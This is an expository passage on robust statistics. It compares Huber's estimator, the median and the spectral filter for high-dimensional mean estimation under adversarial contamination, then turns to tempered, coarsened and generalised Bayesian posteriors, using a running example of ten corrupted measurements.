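$$\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k} - 2\Phi(-k) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For ε = 0.1 the solution is k = 1.14. The analyst's best choice is Huber's loss with the same k.

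The proof first fixes Huber's loss and lets the adversary choose the contamination. The numerator of V is largest when |ψ| = k at every contaminating point, and the denominator is smallest when none of these points falls in the central region where ψ′ = 1. Both happen when all the contamination lies beyond ±k, which is where f₀ puts it. So no symmetric contamination gives Huber's estimator a larger V than f₀ does. The proof then fixes f₀ and lets the analyst choose the estimator. Maximum likelihood has the smallest large-sample variance available, and the maximum likelihood estimator for f₀ is Huber's estimator, because the negative logarithm of f₀ is Huber's loss plus a constant.

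The second half of the proof also shows that minimising Huber's loss is ordinary maximum likelihood under a misspecified model, f₀, which has heavier tails than the normal. In the running example, moving θ from 0 to 1 raised the log-likelihood of each point at 10 by 9.5 nats under the normal model. Under f₀ the gain is only 1.14 nats, because the logarithm of an exponential tail falls linearly with slope k. The ten corrupted points now contribute about 11 nats in favour of θ = 1 and the ninety clean points about 32 nats against it, so the total favours θ = 0 by about 21 nats. Under the normal model, the total favoured θ = 1 by 50 nats.

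The biweight does not correspond to any probability density. Its loss levels off at a constant, so e^(−ρ) does not approach zero and has infinite area. A Bayesian who wants to keep a likelihood can use Huber's f₀ instead. Its logarithm is also concave in θ, as Brunel's 2026 theorem on the large-sample shape of posteriors requires. *Median of Means Principle for Bayesian Inference* (Minsker and Yao, 2022) and *Bayesian Robustness* (Bhatia, Ma and colleagues, 2019) build posteriors around robust estimates of an average.

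### The price on clean data

Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, describes the aim of robust statistics as a procedure that stays reliable and reasonably efficient under small deviations from the model. Efficiency here compares an estimator's variance with that of the mean on clean normal data, where the mean is the best estimator.

On clean data, Huber's estimator with k = 1.14 has a variance 8% higher than the mean's, so the analyst needs about 108 measurements to do as well as the mean does with 100. The median's variance is 57% higher, which raises the number to 157. But symmetric contamination of 10% can raise V to at most 1.49 for Huber's estimator and 1.94 for the median, while it can make V infinite for the mean.

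The estimator adds less variance on clean data when the analyst assumes less contamination. For ε = 0.01, the threshold k is 1.95 and the extra variance is about 1%. The estimator approaches the mean as ε shrinks to zero and k grows, and it approaches the median as ε grows and k shrinks towards zero.

### Ten points placed as badly as possible

A real adversary has no reason to place the ten points symmetrically and would put them all on the same side. This mainly causes bias, and the median is the best choice for limiting bias.

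Suppose 90 clean measurements follow a standard normal distribution, and an adversary places ten more anywhere to the right. The median of all 100 lies between the 50th and 51st smallest values. The corrupted points are all above it, so it exceeds about 50 of the 90 clean ones. This puts the median at Φ⁻¹(50/90), or about 0.14, whether the ten points are at 1, at 10 or at a million. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error when a tenth of the data may come from anywhere.

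The table compares the four estimators. The "worst place" column assumes that the adversary knows which estimator the analyst uses.

| Estimator | Largest influence | Breakdown point | Standard error, 100 clean points | Estimate, ten points at 10 | Estimate, ten points in the worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | unlimited | 1/n | 0.100 | 1.00 | unlimited |
| Median | 1.25 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
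| Huber, k = 1.14 | 1.53 | 1/2 | 0.104 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Biweight, c = 4.685 | 1.77 | just under 1/2 | 0.103 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The biweight gives a perfect answer when the ten points are at 10, because it gives them zero weight. But an adversary who knows about the biweight would put them near 2.3, where they have the most influence. This would move the estimate to 0.20, which is worse than either Huber's estimator or the median, and values of 2.3 are not very unusual in a normal sample. Rejecting extreme values works well against accidental errors, which are often extreme, but an adversary can choose values that are not.

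At this sample size, Huber's estimator and the median each have a typical error of about 0.2 under the worst one-sided attack, counting both bias and sampling error. With much more data, the sampling error becomes negligible and the median is more accurate because its bias is smaller.

If the adversary may also remove good data, the median does worse. Suppose he sees all hundred clean measurements, deletes ten from below the middle, and adds ten above it. The median moves up to about the 60th smallest of the original values, which is 0.25.

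These figures assume that the analyst knows the clean standard deviation is 1. Otherwise she has to estimate it, and the sample standard deviation is no more robust than the mean. The ten points at 10 raise it to about 3.15, and scaling Huber's threshold by that value gives an estimate of 0.40, more than twice as far off. The usual remedy is to scale by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the points from their median, multiplied by 1.48 so that it agrees with the standard deviation on normal data. On the corrupted sample this gives about 1.15, and Huber's estimate is then 0.18.

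### Many dimensions

Now suppose each observation is a vector of p numbers, and the analyst wants to estimate the mean vector. The clean data are normal, with independent coordinates that each have mean zero and variance 1. She measures error by the Euclidean distance between her estimate and the true mean vector.

The obvious approach, taking the median of each coordinate separately, can have an error that grows with the number of coordinates p, even though the unavoidable error for a normal distribution does not. Each median can be off by 0.14. If they are all off at once, the Euclidean error is 0.14√p, which is 1.4 with 100 coordinates and 14 with 10,000.

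The attack that achieves this is hard to spot. Suppose there are 100,000 observations with 100 coordinates each, and the adversary sets 10,000 of them to (1, 1, …, 1). In any one coordinate, 1 is an ordinary value, since about a third of clean values are further than that from zero. The corrupted points are also an ordinary distance from the true mean. They lie exactly 10 from it, while a clean point lies about √p from it, which is 10 here, give or take 0.7. (The adversary could add a little noise so that the corrupted points weren't identical.) But since all the corrupted points lie in the same direction, their effects add up. The sample mean moves by 0.1 in every coordinate, or 1.0 in total, and the coordinatewise median moves by 1.4 in total, although the median was much better than the mean in one dimension.

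The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the observations, doesn't help much, because the same attack moves it by about 1.1. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) concludes that most natural generalisations of the median have an error that grows like ε√p, even with unlimited data.

The Tukey median generalises the median to higher dimensions, and its error is proportional to ε whatever the dimension. It is, in effect, a point close to the middle of the data in every direction at once. There are infinitely many directions to check, and computing the point exactly is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a fast algorithm. Checking only a grid of directions takes time that grows exponentially with the dimension p, and with p = 100 the grid would have more than 10³⁰ directions. Until 2016, analysts therefore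 had to choose between a fast method and an accurate one.

### The spectral filter

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, removed this conflict. They note that statisticians would call their problem estimation under model misspecification. They reject the usual method, maximum likelihood, because the model closest in KL divergence can be far from the true one.

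Their method does not try to find every corrupted point. If the adversary had scattered his 10,000 points at distance 10 in random directions, they would have been very hard to tell from clean ones, but their effects would have nearly cancelled, and the average would have moved by about 0.01. Corrupted points can move the average much only if they lie in roughly the same direction, and Diakonikolas and Kane call such a group a conspiracy.

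A conspiracy shows up in the variance. Suppose that a fraction ε of the points moves the average by δ in some direction. Then those points must lie, on average, at least δ/ε from the true mean in that direction, and they add at least

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the average squared distance from the true mean. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 1, this is 10, in a direction where clean data would give 1.

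The analyst can look for the excess using the sample covariance matrix, without searching every direction. This matrix records the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the data vary most, and the eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. Computers can calculate both quickly, even for large matrices.

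The algorithm for normal data with identity covariance (variance 1 in every direction) goes as follows.

1. Discard any point that is absurdly far from most of the others, at a distance well beyond √p.
2. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the points that remain.
3. Find the direction v in which the variance differs most from 1.
4. If the difference is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), stop and return the average.
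5. Otherwise, measure each point's distance from the average along v. Find a cut-off beyond which there are several times more points than clean normal data could produce, and delete every point beyond it.
6. Return to step 2.

The cut-off in step 5 has the form T + 3√(ελ), where λ is the difference found in step 3. Diakonikolas and colleagues look for a T at which the fraction of points beyond the cut-off exceeds 8e^(−T²/2) plus a small correction. Clean points can account for at most about a quarter of that threshold. Each deletion may therefore remove some good points, but it removes more bad ones, which brings the set closer to the clean sample.

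In the attack with 100 coordinates, the average is 0.1 in every coordinate. Let v be the direction of (1, 1, …, 1). Along v, the data match the running example, with 90% of the points looking like a standard normal sample and the corrupted 10% at 10. The variance is 9.9 along v and about 0.9 in every other direction, so Step 3 picks v, with λ = 8.9.

The second part of the cut-off is 3√(0.1 × 8.9), or 2.8. With T = 4, the rule applies if more than about 1% of the points lie further than 6.8 from the average along v. The corrupted points make up 10% of the data and are all 9 away from the average, so the rule applies. The deletion removes all 10,000 of them and, almost certainly, no clean points. On the second pass the variance is close to 1 in every direction, so the algorithm stops and returns the average of the 90,000 clean points. Its error is about 0.03, against 1.4 for the coordinatewise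 median.

An adversary does more damage by keeping his points closer to the rest. Suppose the analyst stops filtering when no direction has a variance above 1.5, and the adversary's points are ordinary draws shifted by 2.36 along v. The shift adds 0.09 × 2.36², or 0.5, to the variance along v, so the filter leaves the points in and the average stays off by 0.24. This error is the same for p = 100 and p = 1,000,000.

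### Why a normal variance certifies the average

The filter depends on a converse of the conspiracy argument: if no direction has too much variance, then the average must be close to the truth. Diakonikolas and Kane prove it from a condition on the clean sample that they call stability. A set S of points is (ε, δ)-stable around the mean μ if, for every direction v and every subset S′ that contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points,

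$$\left|\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{x \in S'} v\cdot(x-\mu)\right| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{x \in S'} \big(v\cdot(x-\mu)\big)^2 - 1\right| \le \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The condition means that deleting any fraction ε of the clean data cannot change its average or variance much. For a large standard normal sample and ε = 0.1, it holds with δ of about 0.2. Deleting the lowest tenth raises the average by 0.195, and deleting the most extreme tenth lowers the variance from 1 to 0.62.

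If the data contain a fraction ε of corrupted points, the variance in any direction splits into three parts:

$$\text{total} = (1-\varepsilon)\,V_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,V_{\text{bad}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,g^2$$

where g is the gap between the average clean point and the average corrupted point. The analyst observes the total. Stability puts a floor under the clean part, and the second term can't be negative. So a total close to 1 forces g to be small, and the average of all the data is off by at most δ + εg.

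With ε = 0.1 and a total of at most 1.5 in every direction, g is at most 3.24, and the error is at most 0.195 + 0.324, or about 0.52. This bound is larger than the 0.24 in the example because it covers an adversary who deletes good points as well as adding bad ones. According to *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022), many robust algorithms start from the same fact, that a slight modification of a stable distribution cannot move the mean far unless it significantly changes the covariance.

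If the largest variance is 1 + λ, the error is at most a constant times δ + √(ελ). The filter reduces λ until the second term is no larger than the first. The error is then at most a constant times δ, which depends on how well behaved the clean data are.

| Assumption about the clean data | Error, up to a constant | Value at ε = 0.01 | Observations needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 in every direction, tails no heavier than normal | ε√(log 1/ε) | 0.02 | p/ε² |
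| Variance 1 in every direction, bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 | p/ε^(3/2) |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.10 | p/ε |

These errors are the best possible under their assumptions, up to constants. The last row shows why weaker assumptions lead to much larger errors. Suppose the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1. If 1% of her data are at 10 and the rest are at 0, an adversary may have added the 1% to a distribution with mean 0, or the data may be uncorrupted draws from a distribution with mean 0.1 and variance 0.99. She cannot tell which, so an error of order 0.1 is unavoidable. If she knew that the distribution had normal tails, 1% of the data at 10 would clearly indicate tampering.

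For data that are exactly normal, the error floor is proportional to ε, so the filter's error is larger than the floor by a factor of √(log 1/ε). According to Diakonikolas and Kane, when an adversary can both add and remove points, any algorithm that uses the data only through estimated averages needs more than polynomial time to do better. Most known methods are of this kind.

### Variants of the filter

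If the clean data have normal tails, the analyst can set a sharp cut-off for deleting points. If she assumes only bounded variance, clean points can also lie far out, and a fixed cut-off may delete too many of them. For this case, Diakonikolas and Kane recommend random deletion. Their filter gives each of the most extreme εn points along v a score equal to its squared distance from the average, and gives every other point a score of zero. It then deletes each point with probability proportional to its score. Under the stability condition, corrupted points hold at least half of the total score, so on average the filter deletes at least as many corrupted points as clean ones. With probability at least two thirds, it never deletes too many clean points.

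The analyst can also reduce each point's weight in proportion to its score. This avoids randomness but tends to be slower in practice. On real data sets with added adversarial outliers, the random version usually finished within a few passes.

The original filter needs to know the covariance of the clean data. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) shows that essentially the same algorithm works when the bound on the variance is unknown. It also obtains an error of order

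$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}} + \sqrt{\|\Sigma\|\,\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{\|\Sigma\|\log(1/\tau)}{n}}$$

with probability 1 − τ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the coordinates and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. For this the algorithm first averages the data in groups and then filters the group averages. With 100 coordinates of variance 1, 100,000 observations, ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the three terms are 0.03, 0.32 and 0.005. More data would shrink the first and the last, but they are already small beside the one that comes from corruption.

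When the clean data are normal, Diakonikolas and colleagues estimate the covariance by applying the same idea to products of pairs of coordinates, whose averages make up the covariance matrix. This takes on the order of p²/ε² observations, or about a million for 100 coordinates and ε = 0.1. The total variation distance between the fitted and true normal distributions is then at most a constant times ε(log 1/ε)^(3/2), whatever the dimension.

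Filtering also fixes a weakness of Huber's loss in regression, where the analyst predicts a response y from covariates x. The loss caps the effect of an outlying response, but an observation's influence on the regression coefficients is the capped residual multiplied by x, so an adversary can make that influence arbitrarily large by choosing a large enough x. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) runs the spectral filter on the covariates. In that setting the analyst knows the covariates have mean zero and uses the filter only to select a subset of observations whose covariates are well behaved.

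More generally, an analyst who fits a model by minimising an average loss takes repeated steps along an average gradient (the direction in which the loss changes fastest). Diakonikolas and Kane point out that replacing the average gradient at each step with a robust average extends the method to a large part of machine learning. They mention proof-of-concept improvements in the analysis of genetic data and in defences against poisoning.

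### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees hold under adaptive contamination and assume only that the attacker corrupts at most a fraction ε of the observations. The attacker may know the algorithm and have unlimited computing power.

The assumptions all concern the clean data, and some of them are indispensable because no algorithm can estimate the mean from corrupted data for some badly behaved families of distributions. Diakonikolas and Kane give an example in which each distribution takes exactly one value, its mean, with positive probability ε. Without corruption, the first value to appear twice is the mean. But the adversary can replace every copy of that value, and then the data contain no information about the mean.

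The sample must also be large enough for its covariance to be reliable. The theory requires on the order of p/ε² observations, which is 10,000 for 100 coordinates and ε = 0.1. With only 100 observations on 100 coordinates, even clean data would have a variance of about 4 in some direction, and an attack that added less than that could easily be mistaken for chance variation. The theorems also require ε to be smaller than a constant that the proofs do not specify, so they provide no guarantee for the 10% corruption used here.

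An analyst who is wrong about the clean data can lose good observations. Suppose nobody has tampered with the 100,000 observations, but a tenth of them come from a real subgroup whose mean is (1, 1, …, 1). The covariance matrix shows the same excess along v. The filter deletes the subgroup, reports a mean of zero, and leaves a data set that looks normal. Zero is the right answer if she wants the mean of the majority, but it is off by 1.0 as an estimate of the whole population's mean. The deleted points are her only evidence for deciding between the two answers, so she should look at them before discarding them.

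## Tempering and coarsening the likelihood

Huber's estimator and the spectral filter each return a single estimate, whereas a Bayesian analyst wants a posterior distribution. A wrong model can give the posterior the wrong width as well as the wrong centre. The methods in this section raise the likelihood to a power below one, which widens the posterior.

### Intervals with the wrong width

If the model is correct and the sample is large, a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples, a frequency called the interval's coverage. Under misspecification the posterior is still approximately normal and centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, but its width comes from the model, while the estimate's variation across samples depends on the true data distribution.

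Let H be the average curvature of the log-likelihood of one observation at the KL-nearest parameter (minus its second derivative), and let J be the variance of its first derivative there. With n observations,

$$\text{posterior covariance} \approx \frac{H^{-1}}{n}, \qquad \text{sampling covariance of the estimate} \approx \frac{H^{-1} J H^{-1}}{n}$$

The second expression is called the sandwich covariance. If the model is correct, J equals H and the two expressions are equal. For a single parameter, the sandwich covariance equals the variance V/n that Huber used for M-estimators.

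In the normal model with variance 1, H is 1 and J is the true variance of the data. Suppose that variance is 4. With 100 measurements, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 but the sample average has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the 95% interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time. Wu and Martin (2020) note in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* that, in general, coverage can be arbitrarily far from the nominal level.

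A tempered posterior adjusts the width with a power η:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid x) \propto \pi(\theta)\, p(x;\theta)^\eta$$

For the mean of a normal model with variance 1 and a flat prior, raising the likelihood to the power η gives a normal posterior centred at the sample average with variance 1/(ηn), as if the analyst had only ηn measurements. If the data actually have variance 4, setting η to 1/4 gives the posterior the right width.

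Jewson points out that a single power cannot in general correct the widths of the intervals for several parameters at once. Suppose the analyst estimates two means, assuming variance 1 for both, and the true variances are 4 and 1. With η = 1/4, the first interval has the correct width and the second is twice as wide as it should be. With η = 0.625, the nominal 95% interval for the first mean covers it 78% of the time, and the interval for the second covers it 99% of the time.

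### Conditioning on data near the observed data

Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive a power from an assumption about how the data went wrong. They suppose that the model did produce some idealised data X₁, …, Xₙ, which nobody sees, and that the observed data x₁, …, xₙ are a perturbed version of them. Ordinary updating conditions on X being equal to x. Their coarsened posterior conditions on X lying within some distance C of x:

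$$\pi\big(\theta \mid d(X,x) < C\big) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\,\Pr\big(d(X,x) < C \mid \theta\big)$$

Here d compares the two samples as distributions, so the order of the observations is irrelevant. The analyst rarely knows how large the perturbation is, so C is random too. Miller and Dunson give it an exponential prior with rate α, which has mean 1/α. The probability that C exceeds a value c is then e^(−αc), and the probability above becomes

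$$\Pr\big(d(X,x) < C \mid \theta\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\alpha\, d(X,x)} \mid \theta\big]$$

They measure distance by relative entropy, which is another name for KL divergence, and let d be an estimate of the divergence of P_θ from the source P₀. In a very large sample X looks like P_θ, so the expectation approaches

$$e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \| P_\theta)} \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0}[\log p_\theta(x)]\Big) \;\approx\; \prod_{i=1}^n p_\theta(x_i)^{\alpha/n}$$

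The first step drops the part of the divergence that doesn't depend on θ, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate the density of the source. The second step replaces an expectation with the sample average. The result is a tempered likelihood with power α/n.

This power can't be right for small samples, because it exceeds 1 when n is less than α and would make the posterior narrower than the ordinary one. Miller and Dunson work out a correction for data that can take only finitely many values. The observed frequencies in X scatter around those of P_θ, approximately normally, with variance proportional to 1/n. For two distributions that are close together, KL divergence is approximately half a squared distance, so e^(−αd) has the shape of a normal curve with variance proportional to 1/α. Averaging one normal curve over the other adds the variances, and the sum 1/n + 1/α corresponds to a sample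 of size αn/(α + n). The power is therefore

$$\eta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n}$$

The likelihood exponent η is close to 1 when n is much smaller than α, and close to α/n when n is much larger. The effective sample size ηn never exceeds α, so the coarsened posterior eventually stops narrowing as n grows.

Miller and Dunson prove, under mild conditions, that the approximation is good when n is much larger or much smaller than α. When the two are of similar size, the formula interpolates between these cases. For continuous data, they justify the formula only by analogy with the finite case. They tested the approximation on coin tosses, where they could compute the coarsened posterior exactly, and the two curves were indistinguishable in their plots.

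In that test the analyst gives equal prior probability to a fair coin and to a coin of unknown bias. The coin is fair, but recording errors cause 51% of tosses to be recorded as heads. As the tosses accumulate, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair goes to zero. With α = 1,250, the coarsened probability levels off at about 0.96. If 56% of tosses are recorded as heads, the coarsened probability falls to about 0.003, so the method still rejects fairness when the discrepancy is too large to attribute to recording errors.

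### Choosing α

The prior on the distance has mean 1/α, so an analyst with some idea of the perturbation's size can use it to choose α. In a normal model with standard deviation σ, shifting the mean by δ produces a relative entropy of δ²/(2σ²) nats, which suggests α ≈ 2σ²/δ². With σ = 1, α = 50 corresponds to a shift of about 0.2. Miller and Dunson also suggest setting α to the number of observations needed to detect the perturbation.

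Without such knowledge, the analyst can compute the posterior for many values of α and plot how well each fits the data against how complex a model it favours. As α increases, the fit typically improves quickly and then levels off while the complexity keeps growing. The recommended α is at the corner where the fit levels off. For a million tosses with 51% heads, the corner is at about 2,500, but values from about 1,200 to 4,000 give similar results. If α is too small, the posterior is too wide and favours models that are too simple. If the model is exactly right, any coarsening makes the inference worse.

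### Clusters, lags and predictors

Miller and Dunson's experiments mostly concern how complex a model the data require. Ordinary Bayesian updating penalises each extra parameter by about half of log n, while the gain from a better fit grows in proportion to n. If the model is slightly wrong, extra parameters can usually repair a little of the misfit, and with enough data the gain exceeds the penalty. Coarsening keeps the balance between fit and penalty where it would be with about α observations.

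Their first experiment concerns clustering. They took mixtures of two and of four normal distributions, perturbed the shapes slightly, and drew samples of 200 to 20,000 points, five data sets at each size. The model was a mixture of up to 20 normals. As the samples grew, the ordinary posterior added clusters to fit the perturbed shapes. The coarsened posterior, with α = 800 for the two-cluster data and 2,000 for the four-cluster data, strongly supported the true number at every size. (They counted only clusters with more than 2% of the points, and their algorithm only approximates the tempered posterior.)

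They also analysed real measurements of blood cells from transplant patients, which experts had sorted by hand into populations. They used six data sets to choose α = 200 and tested it on six others, scoring agreement with the experts from 0 to 1. The ordinary posterior scored between 0.45 and 0.62. The coarsened posterior scored between 0.88 and 0.998 on five data sets and 0.67 on the sixth, where α = 500 would have given 0.94. One of these data sets has 23,377 cells, so the likelihood was raised to a power below 0.01. This is the strongest of the experiments because the experts labelled the cells independently of the model, although choosing α also required labelled data.

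In an autoregressive model, each value of a time series depends on the previous k values plus noise. Miller and Dunson simulated a series with k = 4 and added a small sine wave that the model cannot represent. With 10,000 observations, the ordinary posterior favoured values of k much greater than 4, while the coarsened posterior with α = 250 favoured 4. In an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015), any α between 100 and 1,200 gave most of the probability to k = 4.

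The earlier version also covers choosing predictors in a regression. The simulated response depended on one predictor through a slightly curved function, and four other predictors were correlated with the first but had no effect. A linear model compensates for the missing curvature by giving some of the irrelevant predictors nonzero coefficients, and the ordinary posterior included more of them as the sample grew to 50,000. At 10,000 observations, its 95% intervals were far from the true values for three of the six coefficients (the constant and five slopes). With α = 50, all six intervals contained the true values, though some were much wider than necessary. Miller and Dunson used their knowledge of the true curve to choose α, which they admit is "cheating".

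They then applied the method to the birthweights of 2,379 infants, with 72 coefficients. The ordinary posterior included about ten predictors. With α = 100 only the baby's length remained, and α = 500 added the mother's weight at delivery and, less certainly, the length of the pregnancy. Nobody knows the correct set of predictors, so this example shows how the method behaves but not how accurate it is.

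*Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (2023) applies the same power to the likelihood of vector autoregressions, in which several time series depend on one another's past. *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors* also tempers the likelihood, to analyse patterns of mutation.

### SafeBayes

In Miller and Dunson's experiments, the ordinary posterior fits the data too closely. The ordinary posterior can also fail to settle near the KL-nearest model, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* with data points that look harmless. They tossed a fair coin for each observation. On heads, they drew x uniformly between −1 and 1 and set y to normal noise around 0. On tails, they set both x and y to 0. The right regression curve is the flat line y = 0, and about half the points lie on it.

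The analyst's model allows polynomials of degree up to 50 and assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The model contains the flat line, which is its closest member to the true distribution in KL divergence. Yet with 100 observations the ordinary posterior produced a wiggly curve that predicted poorly, and in related experiments it favoured ever more complex models as data accumulated. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), the ordinary posterior did very well.

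The noise is zero at x = 0 and positive elsewhere, and no single curve in the model can represent this. A blend of many curves that agree near x = 0 and disagree elsewhere can imitate it. The blend therefore predicts the data better in log score than the flat line, and the posterior stays spread over curves that are individually bad. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The technical conditions of the theorems on posterior concentration exclude such cases.

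Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses η by going through the data in order. For each candidate η, it forms the tempered posterior from the observations so far, computes −log p(next observation; θ) for each θ, and averages this over the posterior. It then adds up these averages over the data and picks the η with the smallest total. Because it scores each curve separately before averaging, a posterior that mixes bad curves scores poorly even if the mixture predicts well. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose η of about 0.4 and predicted very well. Across the experiments, it did much better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right. Grünwald and van Ommen caution that further study is needed to tell whether similar failures occur in real data.

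### Setting the power from the data

Wu and Martin compare SafeBayes with three other ways of choosing η. Holmes and Walker choose η so that an observation is expected to give as much information under the tempered update as it would under the ordinary update if the model were correct. Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the tempered posterior to that of a bootstrap, which refits the model to randomly reweighted data. For a single parameter, this gives η = H/J, the power that reproduces the sandwich variance. Syring and Martin target coverage directly by drawing new samples from the observed data, counting how often the tempered interval contains the original estimate, and adjusting η until it does so 95% of the time.

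In some of Wu and Martin's simulations all four methods worked well, and in others the misspecification was too severe for any of them. Syring and Martin's method tended to have the best coverage. (Martin is an author of both the method and the comparison.)

Coverage here means coverage of the KL-nearest parameter. If the attack has moved that parameter, a perfectly calibrated interval has the stated coverage for the wrong value.

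### Ten corrupted measurements

In the running example, with ten of the 100 measurements at 10, a value of α = 50 gives a power of 50/150, or 1/3. The posterior standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.17, and the 95% interval widens from 0.80–1.20 to 0.66–1.34. The true mean, 0, is now 5.8 posterior standard deviations from the centre instead of ten. The centre stays at 1.0 because the prior is flat and multiplying the log-likelihood by a constant doesn't move its peak.

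| How the analyst sets the power | Power | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 1 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| SafeBayes | 1 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| Coarsening, α = 50 | 0.33 | 0.66 to 1.34 |
| Matching the sandwich variance | 0.10 | 0.38 to 1.62 |
| Coarsening, α = 2 | 0.02 | −0.40 to 2.40 |

SafeBayes doesn't temper the likelihood here. With a flat prior, the tempered posterior has the same centre for every η, so a smaller η only spreads it out and increases the average loss. Grünwald and van Ommen designed SafeBayes for posteriors that fail to concentrate, but this posterior concentrates on the wrong value.

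The last row uses Miller and Dunson's rule with δ = 1, the actual size of the shift. The interval now contains the truth, but it is as wide as it would be with only two measurements. To choose δ, the analyst would also have to know how far the adversary had moved the average. If he had put the ten points at 100, the average would be 10, and the interval with the same δ would run from 8.6 to 11.4.

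An informative prior helps only if it is right. With a normal prior centred at 0 with standard deviation 0.2, the ordinary posterior mean is 0.80 and the tempered one (α = 50) is 0.57. The same prior would pull the estimate towards 0 just as strongly if the true mean were 1 and the data were clean.

According to *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors*, Medina and colleagues showed that tempering a misspecified model brings its posterior closer, in KL divergence, to the posterior of a correct, more flexible model. Tempering has the same effect here. An analyst who knew which ten points were corrupt would have a posterior centred near 0. The KL divergence of her posterior from the ordinary one is about 50 nats, and from the tempered one about 17 nats, which is still very large.

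### Which errors relative entropy tolerates

Coarsening with α = 50 does protect against a different attack, the hardest-to-detect contamination described earlier, which places the corrupted tenth of the data among ordinary values and moves the average to 0.14. With 10,000 measurements, the ordinary 95% interval is roughly 0.12 to 0.16 and excludes the true value, while the coarsened interval is roughly −0.14 to 0.42 and includes it.

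The two attacks corrupt the same fraction of the data but differ greatly in KL divergence. The hidden one puts the source 0.014 nats from the true model, which is within the average tolerance of 1/50, or 0.02. The ten points at 10 put it 4.7 nats away. Even one such point in a hundred would put it about 0.44 nats away, because the normal density at 10 is tiny. Under the exponential prior, a distance greater than 4 nats has probability less than e⁻²⁰⁰. The coarsened posterior conditions on that event anyway and gives the most weight to the parameters that make it least improbable, those near θ = 1. Small errors in the shape of a distribution change the log-probabilities only slightly everywhere, so the KL divergence can stay small even when there are many of them.

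Miller and Dunson are mainly interested in slight changes in shape, and they chose simulations in which the perturbation is small in relative entropy. They say that, at a given level of model complexity, their parameter estimates have very similar bias to the ordinary ones unless the prior is strong. They leave coverage guarantees to future work.

For outliers, they suggest a different distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. This works in the running example, where the normal model with variance 1 that is nearest to the corrupted source in Wasserstein distance has mean 0.14, the same as the median. That mean doesn't change if the corrupted tenth moves from 10 to a million.

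The power formula works only for relative entropy. With another distance, the analyst could simulate data sets from the model and keep those close to the observed one, but Miller and Dunson expect this to be very slow. If the distance is easy to compute and n is large, the analyst can instead use a posterior proportional to π(θ)e^(−αd), which uses the distance d between P_θ and the observed data in place of the log-likelihood.

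## Replacing the log-likelihood with a robust loss

Miller and Dunson's last suggestion, a posterior proportional to π(θ)e^(−αd), contains no likelihood, so it isn't obvious why it should be called a posterior. The usual justification starts from another way of writing Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule as an optimisation problem

Among all probability distributions q over the parameter, the ordinary posterior is the one that minimises

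$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(x_i;\theta)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term is small when q concentrates on parameters that fit the data, and the second is small when q is close to the prior. Without the second term, the solution would put all its probability on the maximum likelihood estimate. The posterior minimises the sum because the two terms combine into KL(q ‖ posterior) − log Z, where Z is the denominator in Bayes' rule, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two arguments are equal.

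This proof never uses the fact that −log p comes from a probability model. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, therefore put any loss ℓ(θ, x) in its place. The solution is the generalised posterior

$$\pi_\ell(\theta \mid x) \propto \pi(\theta)\exp\Big\{-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta,x_i)\Big\}$$

provided that the right-hand side has a finite integral. The multiplier η plays the same part as the power in a tempered posterior. Jewson explains the choice of KL by coherence: an analyst who updates on half the data and then on the other half ends with the same beliefs as one who uses everything at once.

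The parameter no longer has to label a probability model. Knoblauch and colleagues give the example of an analyst who wants beliefs about a median and uses the loss |x − θ|. In the running example, with ten of the 100 measurements at 10, her posterior is centred near the sample median, about 0.14.

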